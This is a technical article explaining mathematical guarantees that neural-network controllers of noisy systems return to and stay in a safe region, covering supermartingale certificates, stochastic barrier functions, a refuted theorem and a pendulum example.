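# Guaranteeing that learned controllers return to safety when their behaviour is random

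## What it means to guarantee a return to safety

A controller is a rule that takes in the condition of a system and picks an action. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the software that keeps a drone level. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its rule from training. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. This works well on control problems that are hard to solve by hand, but it doesn't prove that the resulting controller is safe. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, point out that most training methods designed with safety in mind maximise average reward and only try, by experiment, to make accidents rare. That is a problem for safety-critical systems such as self-driving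 cars and medical devices.

The most familiar kind of safety proof shows that a system never leaves the region its designers count as safe. Such a proof is often impossible when the system faces unpredictable disturbances such as wind or sensor noise, because some sequence of disturbances will push it out whatever the controller does. It may still be true that when the system occasionally leaves the safe region, the controller detects this and the system returns before anything irreparable happens. Engineers say that such a system "recovers" or "stabilises", but those words cover several mathematical properties, some of them much weaker than the words suggest.

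### Two heated rooms

Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2016), in *Deductive Proofs of Almost Sure Persistence and Recurrence Properties*, work with a house that has two adjacent rooms, when it is 6 °C outside. From one step to the next, the temperature $y_i$ of each room becomes

$$y_i' = y_i + b_i(6 - y_i) + a(y_j - y_i) + h_i(y_i) + \nu_i .$$

The second term is the heat that leaks outdoors, and the third is the heat exchanged with the other room. The heater supplies $h_i$, which is larger when the room is cold, and $\nu_i$ is random noise from events such as someone opening a door or the sun coming out.

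The pair of temperatures is the *state*, which is everything about the system at one moment that affects what happens next. The rule that sets the heater is the *controller*, or *policy*. The equation is a *random transition* because the same state and action can lead to different next states. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states over time.

The *safe set* here is a comfort range, 17 to 22 °C in one room and 16 to 23 °C in the other. A *dangerous state* is outside the safe set, but the system can still return from it. A room at 14 °C is an example, because the heater can warm it back up. An *excursion* is a period spent outside the safe set. A *failure state* is one that counts as harm done, and the system usually cannot return from it. The two-room model has no failure states. A burst pipe on a freezing night would be one, but the state would then have to record whether the pipe is intact,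 because the temperatures alone do not determine this.

### Five properties

Write $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $S$ for the safe set, $F$ for the set of failure states and $P$ for probability.

*Invariance* is the classical property. A system that starts in the safe set never leaves it, whatever the noise does:

$$x_0 \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x_t \in S \text{ for every } t .$$

*Epsilon-safety* allows for a small probability $\varepsilon$ of ever being unsafe during a stated period of $T$ steps:

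$$P(x_t \in S \text{ for all } t \le T) \ge 1 - \varepsilon .$$

*Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Prandini, 2008) uses this finite-period probability, with temperature regulation as its case study. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) obtains the bound by giving each step its own allowance of risk and adding up the allowances. If the total is 1% over 10,000 steps, an equal split allows a risk of one in a million per step. Over unlimited time, the allowances have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay below $\varepsilon$.

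*Recurrence* drops the demand that the system stay put. However often it leaves the safe set, it comes back with probability 1:

$$P(\text{for every } n \text{ there is an } m \ge n \text{ with } x_m \in S) = 1 .$$

*Persistence* swaps the order of the two conditions. With probability 1 there comes a time after which the system is in the safe set for good:

$$P(\text{there is an } n \text{ such that } x_m \in S \text{ for every } m \ge n) = 1 .$$

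A persistent system is also recurrent, but a recurrent one may keep leaving and returning for ever. In the heated rooms example, a change in the noise is enough to lose persistence, even with the same house and heater. When the noise never exceeds 0.01 degrees per step, Chakarov and colleagues prove persistence, meaning that the temperature in each room eventually settles into a band 0.9 degrees wide and stays there. When the noise is much stronger and follows a bell curve, so it has no upper limit, persistence fails. They prove recurrence instead, for a band 2.7 to 2.9 degrees wide.

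The *reach-avoid property* brings in failure. The system reaches a target set $G$ without first entering a failure state, with at least a stated probability $p$:

$$P(\text{for some } t,\; x_t \in G \text{ and } x_s \notin F \text{ for all } s \le t) \ge p .$$

A return to safety can be expressed with a dangerous state as the starting point and the safe set as the target. The time allowed may be limited or unlimited, and *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives conditions for both cases.

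Invariance can be checked one step at a time, by asking whether any possible next state from each safe state lies outside the safe set. Recurrence, persistence and the reach-avoid property concern whole trajectories. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) defines a specification as a set of trajectories, so a guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the system's trajectory belongs to that set. This bound can be high, or even 1, when no single step is predictable.

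Suppose a system is safe when a fair coin lands heads and unsafe when it lands tails. Each toss is unpredictable, but the chance of $n$ tails in a row is $2^{-n}$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. After any toss, heads will therefore come up again with probability 1, so it comes up infinitely often with probability 1. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) builds on a general version of this argument, Orey's theorem. Suppose that from every state in a region $A$ the chance of ever reaching a region $B$ is at least some fixed positive number. Then, with probability 1, a trajectory that visits $A$ infinitely often also visits $B$ infinitely often.

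This generality weakens the guarantee. Abate and Ichtchenko also prove that adding or deleting any finite beginning of a trajectory does not change whether it is recurrent or persistent. A proof of recurrence alone is therefore compatible with any behaviour over the next million steps.

### Three states

We can compute all of this exactly in a small example. Suppose the system is always in one of three states: safe, dangerous or failure. From safe, it moves to dangerous with probability 0.01 per step and otherwise stays safe. From dangerous, it moves back to safe with probability 0.9 and to failure with probability 0.0001, and otherwise stays dangerous. Failure is permanent.

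An excursion ends when the system leaves the dangerous state, which happens with probability 0.9001 per step. Of these excursions, 0.0001/0.9001, or one in 9,001, end in failure. The reach-avoid probability, that of getting from dangerous to safe without failing, is therefore about 0.99989.

The system keeps leaving the safe state, and the risk of failure accumulates. It spends an average of 100 steps in the safe state and then about 1.11 in the dangerous one, which makes a cycle of roughly 101 steps. On average, it takes 9,001 cycles for one to end in failure, so the mean time to failure is about 910,000 steps. Failures arrive at a nearly constant rate, and the probability of one within $T$ steps is close to $1 - e^{-T/910{,}000}$. This is 1.1% over 10,000 steps, 10% over 100,000 and 67% over a million.

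If the system runs for ever, it fails with probability 1. Orey's theorem guaranteed a return in the coin example, but here it guarantees failure. From the safe state, the chance of failing within two steps is always at least one in a million, so a system that kept returning to safety for ever would also have to fail. The system is therefore not recurrent, even though it returns from all but one in 9,001 excursions.

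Whether the system is epsilon-safe depends on what counts as unsafe. If only failure counts, it is safe over 10,000 steps with $\varepsilon$ at about 0.011. If the dangerous state counts too, the chance of staying safe is 37% over 100 steps and effectively zero over 10,000.

The speed of return matters as well as its probability, because each step in danger is another chance to fail. If the chance of getting back falls from 0.9 to 0.45 per step and nothing else changes, the average excursion lasts 2.2 steps, about one excursion in 4,500 ends in failure, and the risk over 10,000 steps roughly doubles.

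If we remove the failure state and add its probability of 0.0001 to the probability of staying in danger, the system returns from every excursion with probability 1, so recurrence holds. Persistence fails because the system always slips back into danger. In the long run it spends a fraction $0.01/(0.01+0.9)$ of the time in danger, about 1.1%, and this never improves. The figure matches the earlier 1.1% because the system spends about 110 of every 10,000 steps in danger, and in the first version each of those steps carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. Whether being in danger 1.1% of the time is acceptable depends on what the dangerous state is, and it is fine if that state is a chilly living room.

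All these figures assume that the transition probabilities out of a state are the same on every visit, however the system got there. The states must be defined so that this holds, which is easy to get wrong in practice. If some excursions come from a fault that the controller handles badly every time, then "dangerous" is really two states with different probabilities, and averaging over both gives the wrong risk for a system that already has the fault.

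### Returning, eventually

Excursions in the three-state example are short, but the definition of recurrence does not require that. For example, suppose a symmetric random walk starts at position 1 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step, and every position at or below 0 is safe. The walk reaches 0 with probability 1, but the expected time to get there is infinite.

The second claim has a short proof. Let $m$ be the expected number of steps from 1 to 0. The first step takes one unit of time. Half the time it lands on 0 and the walk is done. The other half it lands on 2, and the walk must first get from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0, each of which takes $m$ on average. Hence

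$$m = 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2m = 1 + m ,$$

which no finite number satisfies.

Half of all walks return after a single step, but the average return time is infinite because a few walks take extremely long. About 8% are still outside the safe set after 100 steps, 0.8% after 10,000 and 0.08% after a million, so the remaining fraction falls only tenfold for each hundredfold increase in steps. If every step outside the safe set carried even a tiny risk of failure, as in the three-state example, much of the harm would happen during these long walks.

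Abate and Ichtchenko describe this walk as a gambler's fortunes in a casino. While solvent, the gambler plays with a fair coin, and ends up in debt with probability 1, after an infinite expected time. While the gambler is in debt, the casino uses a slightly biased coin with a winning chance of $(1-\varepsilon)/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the bias. The chance of climbing back from a debt of one dollar is then $(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$. With a bias of 0.01 that is 0.98, so the gambler would on average recover about fifty times before falling into debt permanently. The game has no failure state, and every step can go either way. Even after forty recoveries in a row, the next one is not certain.

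A useful guarantee therefore has to bound the time the system spends outside the set, as well as ensure that it returns with probability 1. In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) note that systems in safety-critical applications should also spend as little time as possible outside the set, and they bound the number of steps spent there as well as proving persistence.

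### Supermartingales

Most proofs of these properties rest on one idea from probability theory. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity $Z_0, Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ whose expected next value is never above its present value:

$$E[Z_{t+1} \mid Z_0, \dots, Z_t] \le Z_t .$$

The fortune of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games is an example. It can rise a lot on any given step, but it does not rise on average.

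If the quantity is also never negative, there is a limit on how high it is likely to climb. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at $z$ ever reaches a level $L$ with probability at most $z/L$:

$$P\big(\sup_t Z_t \ge L\big) \le \frac{z}{L} .$$

Chatterjee and colleagues state the result as one of the two facts their methods rely on. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) still uses it, under the name Ville's maximal inequality.

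Suppose we freeze the quantity when it first reaches $L$ or more. Freezing does not raise the average, so the expected value at any later time is still at most $z$. Trajectories that have reached $L$ have a frozen value of at least $L$, and the others have a value of at least 0 because the quantity is nonnegative. Therefore $L$ times the probability of having reached $L$ by that time is at most $z$. Dividing by $L$ and letting time go to infinity shows that the probability of ever reaching $L$ is at most $z/L$. Without nonnegativity, large negative values on some trajectories could offset large positive ones on others.

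The random walk is a first application. If we freeze the walk when it hits 0, it becomes a nonnegative fair game that starts at 1, so it reaches $N$ before 0 with probability at most $1/N$. It can't stay between 0 and $N$ forever, because with probability 1 it eventually takes $N$ downward steps in a row. It therefore hits 0 with probability at least $1 - 1/N$. This holds for every $N$, so the walk hits 0 with probability 1.

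In general the state is not itself a supermartingale, so one must find a function of the state that is. Such a function is a *certificate*: its properties can be checked one step ahead from each state, and they prove a claim about all trajectories. For a single excursion in the three-state example, suppose the function is 0 at safe, 1 at failure and 1/9,001 at dangerous. Its expected value after one step from the dangerous state is still 1/9,001, and the inequality correctly gives a chance of at most 1 in 9,001 that the excursion ends in failure. Over unlimited time failure is certain, so no certificate could give a bound below 1.

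A well-chosen function can give a much tighter bound than a naive one. The running example of Henzinger and colleagues is a walk that starts between 2 and 3, moves at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1, and gets stuck for ever if it passes 100. They ask whether it visits the region at or below 0 infinitely often. The walk drifts downwards by half a unit per step on average, so only getting stuck can prevent this. A good choice of function is $Z = e^{1.5x}$, where $x$ is the position. Each step multiplies $Z$ by about 0.985 on average, so $Z$ is a supermartingale, and the probability of ever passing 100 is at most $e^{1.5 \cdot 3}/e^{1.5 \cdot 100}$, which is less than one in $10^{63}$.

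Supermartingales also bound the expected time to return. Suppose a nonnegative quantity starts at $z$ and its expected value falls by at least $c$ per step everywhere outside the safe set. The total expected fall cannot exceed $z$, so the expected number of steps until return is at most $z/c$. In the three-state example without failure, assigning 0 to safe and 1 to dangerous gives an expected fall of 0.9 per step and a bound of $1/0.9$, or 1.11 steps, which is exact. No such function exists for the symmetric random walk, since its expected return time is infinite. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024), which treats the related question of whether a randomised program halts, traces functions of this kind back to Foster's work on Markov chains. It distinguishes halting with probability 1 from the stronger property of halting in finite expected time. The rule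 that Chakarov and colleagues use for recurrence is nearly the same as Foster's. It requires a fixed expected fall outside the safe set, and inside it only that the expected rise per step stay below some constant.

An expected fall at every step does not guarantee persistence. Chakarov and colleagues construct a walk on the integers 0, −1, −2 and so on. From position $-j$ it jumps back to 0 with probability $0.5/(j+1)$ and otherwise moves down by one, so its expected position falls by at least half a unit at every step. The jumps become rarer as the walk descends, but with probability 1 they never stop. If the safe set is everything at or below −10, the walk enters and leaves it infinitely often. The maximal inequality does not apply because the position has no lower bound, and a single step can undo any amount of progress. Chakarov and colleagues show that a steady expected fall does give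 persistence if there is a fixed limit on how much one step can change the value.

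## A barrier that random noise can cross

To prove invariance, engineers usually use a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so it measures how much room the system has left. The controller may choose any action that does not make $h$ fall too fast, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge. In its simplest form the rule is

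$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -h .$$

Suppose a car is following another, and $h$ is the gap between them in metres beyond some minimum. With 20 metres to spare, the car may close the gap at up to 20 metres per second. With one metre to spare it may close at up to 1 metre per second, and at the minimum gap it may not close in at all. If the car always closes at the fastest permitted rate, $h$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$, so under this rule $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-t}$. Starting from 20 metres, $h$ may fall to about a millimetre after ten seconds, but it never reaches zero. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) gives the general theorem, in which the fastest permitted rate is a suitable increasing function of $h$ instead of $h$ itself.

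The rule restricts only the present action, which makes it convenient for learned controllers. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) describes a *safety filter*, which replaces the action proposed by another controller with the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition. The other controller can be an unverified neural network, because the proof relies only on the barrier condition.

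### A false theorem

*Brownian motion* is the continuous-time counterpart of the random walk. Over any period of length $t$ it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance $t$, whatever it did before. Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021) extended the barrier rule to systems with this kind of noise. A Brownian path is too jagged to have a rate of change, so Clark used the *drift* of $h$, the rate at which its expected value changes. His theorem was that if the drift of $h$ is always at least $-h$, the system stays in the safe set forever with probability 1. He also reported that the barrier kept several simulated agents from colliding.

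Clark and Fan (2023) refuted the theorem in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* with a simple counterexample. Let $x$ be uncontrolled Brownian motion, let the safe set be $x \ge 0$, and let $h(x) = x$. The drift of $h$ is 0, and $0 \ge -x$ whenever $x$ is positive, so the condition holds. The theorem would then imply that Brownian motion starting in the safe set never becomes negative, which is false.

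It becomes negative quite quickly. Once a path has touched 0, it is equally likely to be above or below 0 at any later time. The chance that it has touched 0 by time $t$ is therefore twice the chance that it is below 0 at time $t$. For a path that starts at 1 this is

$$2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(1/\sqrt{t}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result is 0.32 at time 1 and 0.92 at time 100, and it tends to 1. The average position is 1 throughout, because paths that have wandered far upwards balance those that have gone below zero. Clark's condition constrains this average, and a healthy average is compatible with nearly every path having left the safe set.

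So and colleagues cite five later papers that relied on the theorem. Clark co-authored the refutation, and in *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’* (Clark, 2025) he agrees that the theorem is incorrect.

### The gap in the proof

Clark's proof compares $h$ with an artificial process $U$ that starts at a small level $\theta$ just above zero. While $h$ is below $\theta$, $U$ has the same noise as $h$ and drifts downwards at the constant rate $\theta$. While $h$ is above $\theta$, $U$ stays constant.

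If $h$ never falls below $U$, it is enough to show that $U$ does not fall far. $U$ never rises above $\theta$, and its average falls by at most $\theta$ per unit of time. By an inequality related to the maximal inequality, $U$ then drops to $-\varepsilon$ by time $t$ with probability at most $\theta t/\varepsilon$. Since $\theta$ can be arbitrarily small, the probability that $h$ drops to $-\varepsilon$ by time $t$ would have to be zero.

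Clark proved that $h$ stays above $U$ by induction over successive spells below and above $\theta$. During a spell below $\theta$, the drift of $h$ is at least $-h$, which is at least $-\theta$, so $U$ falls at least as fast as $h$. During a spell above $\theta$, $U$ stays constant at or below $\theta$. Both steps are correct, but the induction covers only the times that belong to some numbered spell. Once a Brownian path reaches $\theta$, it crosses $\theta$ infinitely often in every interval that starts then, however short, so there is no next crossing and the spells cannot be numbered in order.

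So and colleagues prove this with a symmetry argument. At any fixed time after the path reaches $\theta$, however soon, it is below $\theta$ with probability one half, so an immediate recrossing has probability at least one half. By Blumenthal's zero-one law, an event that depends only on the immediate future of a Brownian path has probability 0 or 1, so the probability here is 1. The same argument applies to each later crossing. The infinitely many crossings in this induction all happen within a single instant, and the proof does not cover what happens after the path first comes near the edge.

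### Barriers that grow to infinity

Clark's paper also contains a *reciprocal barrier*, a function $B$ such as $1/h$ that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The condition limits the drift of $B$ to an allowance that can be large far from the edge but shrinks to zero at it. Clark's original proof used the same faulty induction. So and colleagues could neither repair the proof nor find a counterexample, and instead proved the theorem in a different way.

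The proof is short if the allowance never exceeds some constant $c$. Over a period of length $T$, the quantity $B + c(T-t)$ is then a nonnegative supermartingale. By the maximal inequality, $B$ reaches a level $K$ within the period with probability at most $(B_0 + cT)/K$, where $B_0$ is its starting value. The system can reach the edge only if $B$ passes every level $K$, so the probability of reaching it is zero. If the allowance has no upper limit, it can be large only far from the edge. For this case, So and colleagues use *local time*, a measure of how long a path lingers at a given level. Clark's reply also contains a corrected proof.

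Plain Brownian motion fails the reciprocal condition, as it should. Noise raises the average of $1/x$ even when the average of $x$ is unchanged, and the drift of $1/x$ is $1/x^3$, which grows without bound as $x$ approaches zero. To satisfy the condition, a controller has to push away from the edge with a force of roughly $1/x$, which is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 1,000 at a distance of 0.001.

Work by So and colleagues shows that whether an unlimited force is enough depends on how quickly the ratio of drift to squared noise grows near the edge. Suppose this ratio is $\gamma/h^p$, for positive constants $\gamma$ and $p$.

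- If $p$ is less than 1 and the noise does not fade out, the system reaches the edge with positive probability. For example, with unit noise and a drift of $h^{-1/2}$, the push is 100 at a distance of 0.0001 and grows without limit. Their formula still gives a probability of $5e^{-4}$, or 9%, that a system starting at $h = 1$ reaches the edge.
- If $p$ is 1, the system never reaches the edge provided that $\gamma$ is at least one half.
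- If $p$ is greater than 1, any positive $\gamma$ is enough.

The one half has a geometric explanation. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, note that the distance $Y$ from the origin of a point in $d$-dimensional Brownian motion has drift $(d-1)/(2Y)$. With $d = 2$ the coefficient is one half, and the point never lands exactly on a given spot in the plane, although it comes arbitrarily close. With $d = 1$ there is no drift, and the path hits zero. The reciprocal barrier $1/h$ requires a coefficient of about 1 near the edge, as in three dimensions, which is about twice what is necessary. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems and Safety-critical Control Designs*, give other sufficient conditions for safety with probability 1, and a weaker barrier that only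 gives a probability of safety.

### Motors and brakes

No motor can supply a force that grows without limit. Wang and colleagues compare two one-dimensional systems that must keep $x$ below 1. Without noise, the reciprocal barrier asks for a control of $-1$ at the edge, which is enough to cancel the system's own motion. With noise of size $\sigma$, the control must also include a term $-\sigma^2/(1-x)$, which goes to minus infinity. (Their printed formula has twice this term, because a factor of one half has gone missing.)

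In a simulation, a car with noisy speed and distance closed in on a slower one, with 20 runs for each setting. With unlimited braking, the reciprocal barrier kept the car safe in 90% of the runs. When braking was capped at half the acceleration of gravity, this fell to 25%. A milder barrier, which only requires that the drift of $h$ is never negative, went from 70% to 65%, a difference of one run. The controller with the stronger guarantee did much worse with realistic brakes because it relied on braking forces that were no longer available.

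The reciprocal barrier failed in two of 20 runs even with unlimited braking, although the theorem rules out failures. This is probably because the simulation advanced in steps of 0.0005 seconds, and the controller cannot react to the noise within a step.

### Bounded sets and unbounded noise

A digital controller always works in steps. In each step the noise arrives after the controller has chosen its action, so even an infinitely strong motor cannot guarantee invariance. Take

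$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is standard normal noise and the safe set runs from $-5$ to $5$. The factor 0.5 represents a controller that removes half of any deviation at each step.

From $x = 0$, the system leaves if the noise is larger than 5 in either direction, which has a probability of 5.7 in ten million. The probability is higher from every other point, reaching 0.6% at the edge. The chance of staying inside for $N$ steps is therefore at most $(1 - 5.7 \times 10^{-7})^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows, so the system eventually leaves with probability 1. A better controller can only delay this. The best possible one would aim for 0 at every step and keep the system inside for about 1.7 million steps on average, compared with about 68,000 for the controller above.

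*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) points out that a constant risk at every step rules out any guarantee over unlimited time. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) gives a sharper result for closed and bounded safe sets. If the system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever from at least one state, then some part of the safe set is invariant with probability 1.

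If the noise is normally distributed and the safe set is closed and bounded, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every state. Let $V(x)$ be this probability starting from $x$, which equals the average of $V$ over the possible next states. $V$ has a maximum on the safe set. Suppose that maximum is positive. From a state where $V$ reaches it, the average can be that high only if $V$ also reaches it at the next state with probability 1, so the system would never leave the set of states where $V$ is highest. This is impossible, because at every step normal noise has some chance of pushing the system out of any bounded set.

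*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner et al., 2025) states that exit is certain whenever the noise is unbounded. This is too strong if the safe set is also unbounded. Suppose $x_{t+1} = x_t + 1 + w_t$, where $w_t$ is independent standard normal noise and every $x \ge 0$ is safe. The expected value of $e^{-2x}$ stays constant, so from $x = 5$ the maximal inequality bounds the chance of ever leaving by $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The system moves away from the edge fast enough that the risks at each step add up to a small total. Invariance still fails, because every step carries some risk of exit.

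The safe set can be invariant if the noise is bounded. If $w_t$ in the first example never exceeded 2.5 in size, the next state from anywhere in the safe set would be at most $2.5 + 2.5 = 5$ from the centre, so it would still be in the set.

With normal noise the system leaves the safe set but always returns, so it is recurrent. The expected value of $x^2$ after one step is $0.25x^2 + 1$, so outside the safe set it falls by at least 17.75 per step. The bound on return times in the previous section shows that a system at $x = 6$ returns within $36/17.75$, or about two, steps on average. It returns on the next step with probability 0.98. In the long run $x$ is normally distributed with variance $4/3$, and it is outside the safe set about 1 step in 67,000.

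### Guarantees for a fixed period

Most of the work on noisy barriers now aims for epsilon-safety over a fixed period. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, use a function $B$ that is nonnegative everywhere, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and has a drift of at most $\beta$ inside it. The system then leaves within time $T$ with probability at most

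$$B(x_0) + \beta T .$$

The bound again follows from the maximal inequality, applied to $B + \beta(T-t)$. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the same bound for discrete-time systems. Santoyo and colleagues need the allowance $\beta$ because, as they note, no supermartingale can serve as a barrier on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. Such a barrier would give a positive chance of staying inside for ever, which the noise rules out.

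The bound depends heavily on the choice of $B$. In the example above, the true probability of leaving within 100 steps, starting at 0, is about 0.15%. With $B = x^2/25$, $\beta$ is 0.04 and the bound is 400%, which is useless. With $B = e^{0.33(x^2 - 25)}$, $\beta$ is about 0.00023 and the bound is 2.3%.

Fushimi and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated pendulum balanced upright, over 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. A function linear in $h$ gave a bound of 21.1% on the probability of leaving the safe set, compared with 0.16% for a quadratic function and 0.10% for an exponential one. They also added a controller to the earlier example of $h(x) = x$ with unit noise and a start at $x = 1$. Without control, Brownian motion has a 41% chance of reaching 0 by time 1.5. With their filter, the probability of being below 0 at any of the 150 steps in that time is at most 1.5%. By their formula,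 the filter never needs to push harder than 25 inside the safe set, so a motor with limited force can provide this guarantee.

A bound that is too high does not show that a system is unsafe, since a better barrier function might give a lower one. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) gives conditions for continuous time that are both necessary and sufficient.

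Mestres and colleagues bound a probability at each step instead of an expected value. Their *probabilistic barrier function* requires that from every safe state, some action keeps $h$ from shrinking by more than a set factor with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking such an action at every step keeps the system safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 12%. Raising it to 99% would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0005.

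A small $\delta$ requires a large safety margin when the designer does not know the distribution of the noise. If only the noise's effect on the mean and variance of $h$ is known, the condition requires a margin of $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations, which is 3 for $\delta = 0.1$ and about 45 for $\delta = 0.0005$. If the noise were known to be normal, 1.3 and 3.3 standard deviations would be enough. In simulation, far fewer runs failed than the bound allows, but the methods with fewer violations generally ran out of permissible actions at lower noise levels. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) addresses the same problem for controllers with limited inputs.

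Mestres and colleagues also sent a four-legged robot across a slanted ramp, three metres long and one metre wide, covered with slippery plates. They first recorded 5,000 steps on the course to measure the disturbances. The robot consistently slid out of the safe set with both its ordinary controller and a barrier filter that did not account for the noise. With the probabilistic filter, it stayed inside in four runs out of five.

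The guarantee did not help in the fifth run, because the barrier condition applies only to states inside the safe set and the probability bound covers only the time up to the first exit. *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) treats recovery from an unsafe starting point as a separate property. A barrier filter needs an additional rule, such as a backup controller, for states outside the safe set, and a separate proof that the rule brings the system back.

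## A noisy pendulum with a neural controller

Proving that a system returns to safety requires a rule that applies outside the safe set. A common test problem is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must hold upright. Its state consists of the angle from upright and the angular velocity, which both range from −3 to 3 in Ansaripour and colleagues' version. An angle of 3 radians is almost straight down. At each step, a neural network chooses the motor's torque, and random noise shifts the velocity by up to 0.002 and the angle by up to 0.005. The rod is in a dangerous state when its angle is within 0.1 of either limit and it is swinging away from upright. All other states count as safe.

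### A function that falls until the system is safe

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, prove that a neural controller returns to safety by means of a *ranking supermartingale*. This is a function $V$ of the state that is never negative and whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$ per step everywhere outside the safe set $S$:

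$$E[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le V(x) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \notin S .$$

Computer scientists introduced these functions in 2013 to prove that randomised programs halt. In those proofs, $V$ is a kind of estimate of how much work the program has left.

The bound on return times from the first section implies that the system takes at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average to reach $S$. This average is finite, so the system returns with probability 1. The chance that it is still outside $S$ after $t$ steps is at most $V(x_0)/(\varepsilon t)$. For example, if $V(x_0) = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the system takes at most 20 steps on average to return, and the chance that it takes 2,000 steps or more is at most 1%.

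Lechner and colleagues emphasise the time bound. The classical tool for proving stability is a *Lyapunov function*, which falls along every trajectory of a system without noise. Versions for noisy systems have existed since the 1960s, but they don't bound how long stabilisation takes. If a self-driving car is far over the speed limit, it isn't enough to know that it will eventually slow to below it.

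So far this proves only that the system reaches the safe set. To show that it stays there, Lechner and colleagues assume that the set is *closed under the dynamics*, which means that no possible noise can take the system out of it. They note that this reduces stability to reachability, since a system that reaches the set once never leaves. They defend the assumption by arguing that systems usually move little near their stable points. It is a strong assumption for a set like the pendulum's, which covers about 98% of the state space and directly borders the dangerous states. Someone would also have to know that the set is closed before the controller exists.

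### Three conditions

Ansaripour and colleagues aimed to remove this assumption. Their *stabilizing ranking supermartingale* is a function $V$ that, together with three positive constants $\varepsilon$, $M$ and $\delta$, satisfies the following conditions.

1. $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
2. Wherever $V(x) \ge M$, the expected value of $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in the next step.
3. In every state outside the safe set, $V(x) \ge M + L\Delta + \delta$.

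Here $L$ is the *Lipschitz constant* of $V$, a limit on how much $V$ can change per unit of distance, and $\Delta$ is the largest distance the system can move in one step. $V$ can therefore change by at most $L\Delta$ per step.

The conditions divide the safe set into a core, where $V \le M$, and a buffer around it. A single step from the core can raise $V$ to at most $M + L\Delta$, which is still inside the safe set by a margin of $\delta$. $V$ is required to decrease in the buffer as well as outside the safe set, so the system tends to return to the core before it leaves the safe set.

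The proof of persistence starts with the core. Since $V$ falls by $\varepsilon$ on average wherever it exceeds $M$, the system reaches the core with probability 1 from any state. Suppose that it then steps out. To leave the safe set, $V$ has to climb from at most $M + L\Delta$ to at least $M + L\Delta + \delta$. By the maximal inequality, this happens with probability at most

$$p = \frac{M + L\Delta}{M + L\Delta + \delta} < 1 .$$

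Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that a system in the core ever leaves the safe set with probability at most $p$. If it does leave, it returns to the core, and the same bound applies again. The chance of more than $N$ departures from the safe set is then at most $p^N$, which tends to zero, so with probability 1 the system eventually stays in the safe set for ever. They derive a second result from the same bound. If $\Gamma$ is the largest value of $V$ in the safe set, the expected number of steps spent outside the safe set, over all time, is at most

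$$\frac{V(x_0)}{\varepsilon} + \frac{(M + L\Delta)(\Gamma + L\Delta)}{\delta\,\varepsilon} .$$

### The learner and the verifier

A suitable $V$ for a neural controller is hard to guess, so Ansaripour and colleagues make $V$ a neural network too and train the two together. One program, the learner, proposes a controller and a certificate, and another, the verifier, searches for states where the certificate fails. Lechner and colleagues used the same loop with a fixed controller, adapting it from earlier work on systems without noise.

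Ordinary reinforcement learning produces the initial controller, with a reward of 1 for each step in the safe set and 0 otherwise. For the pendulum, the reward instead falls smoothly with distance from upright. $M$ can be fixed at 1, because multiplying $V$ by a positive constant preserves all three conditions. The last layer of the certificate network always gives a positive output, so the first condition holds.

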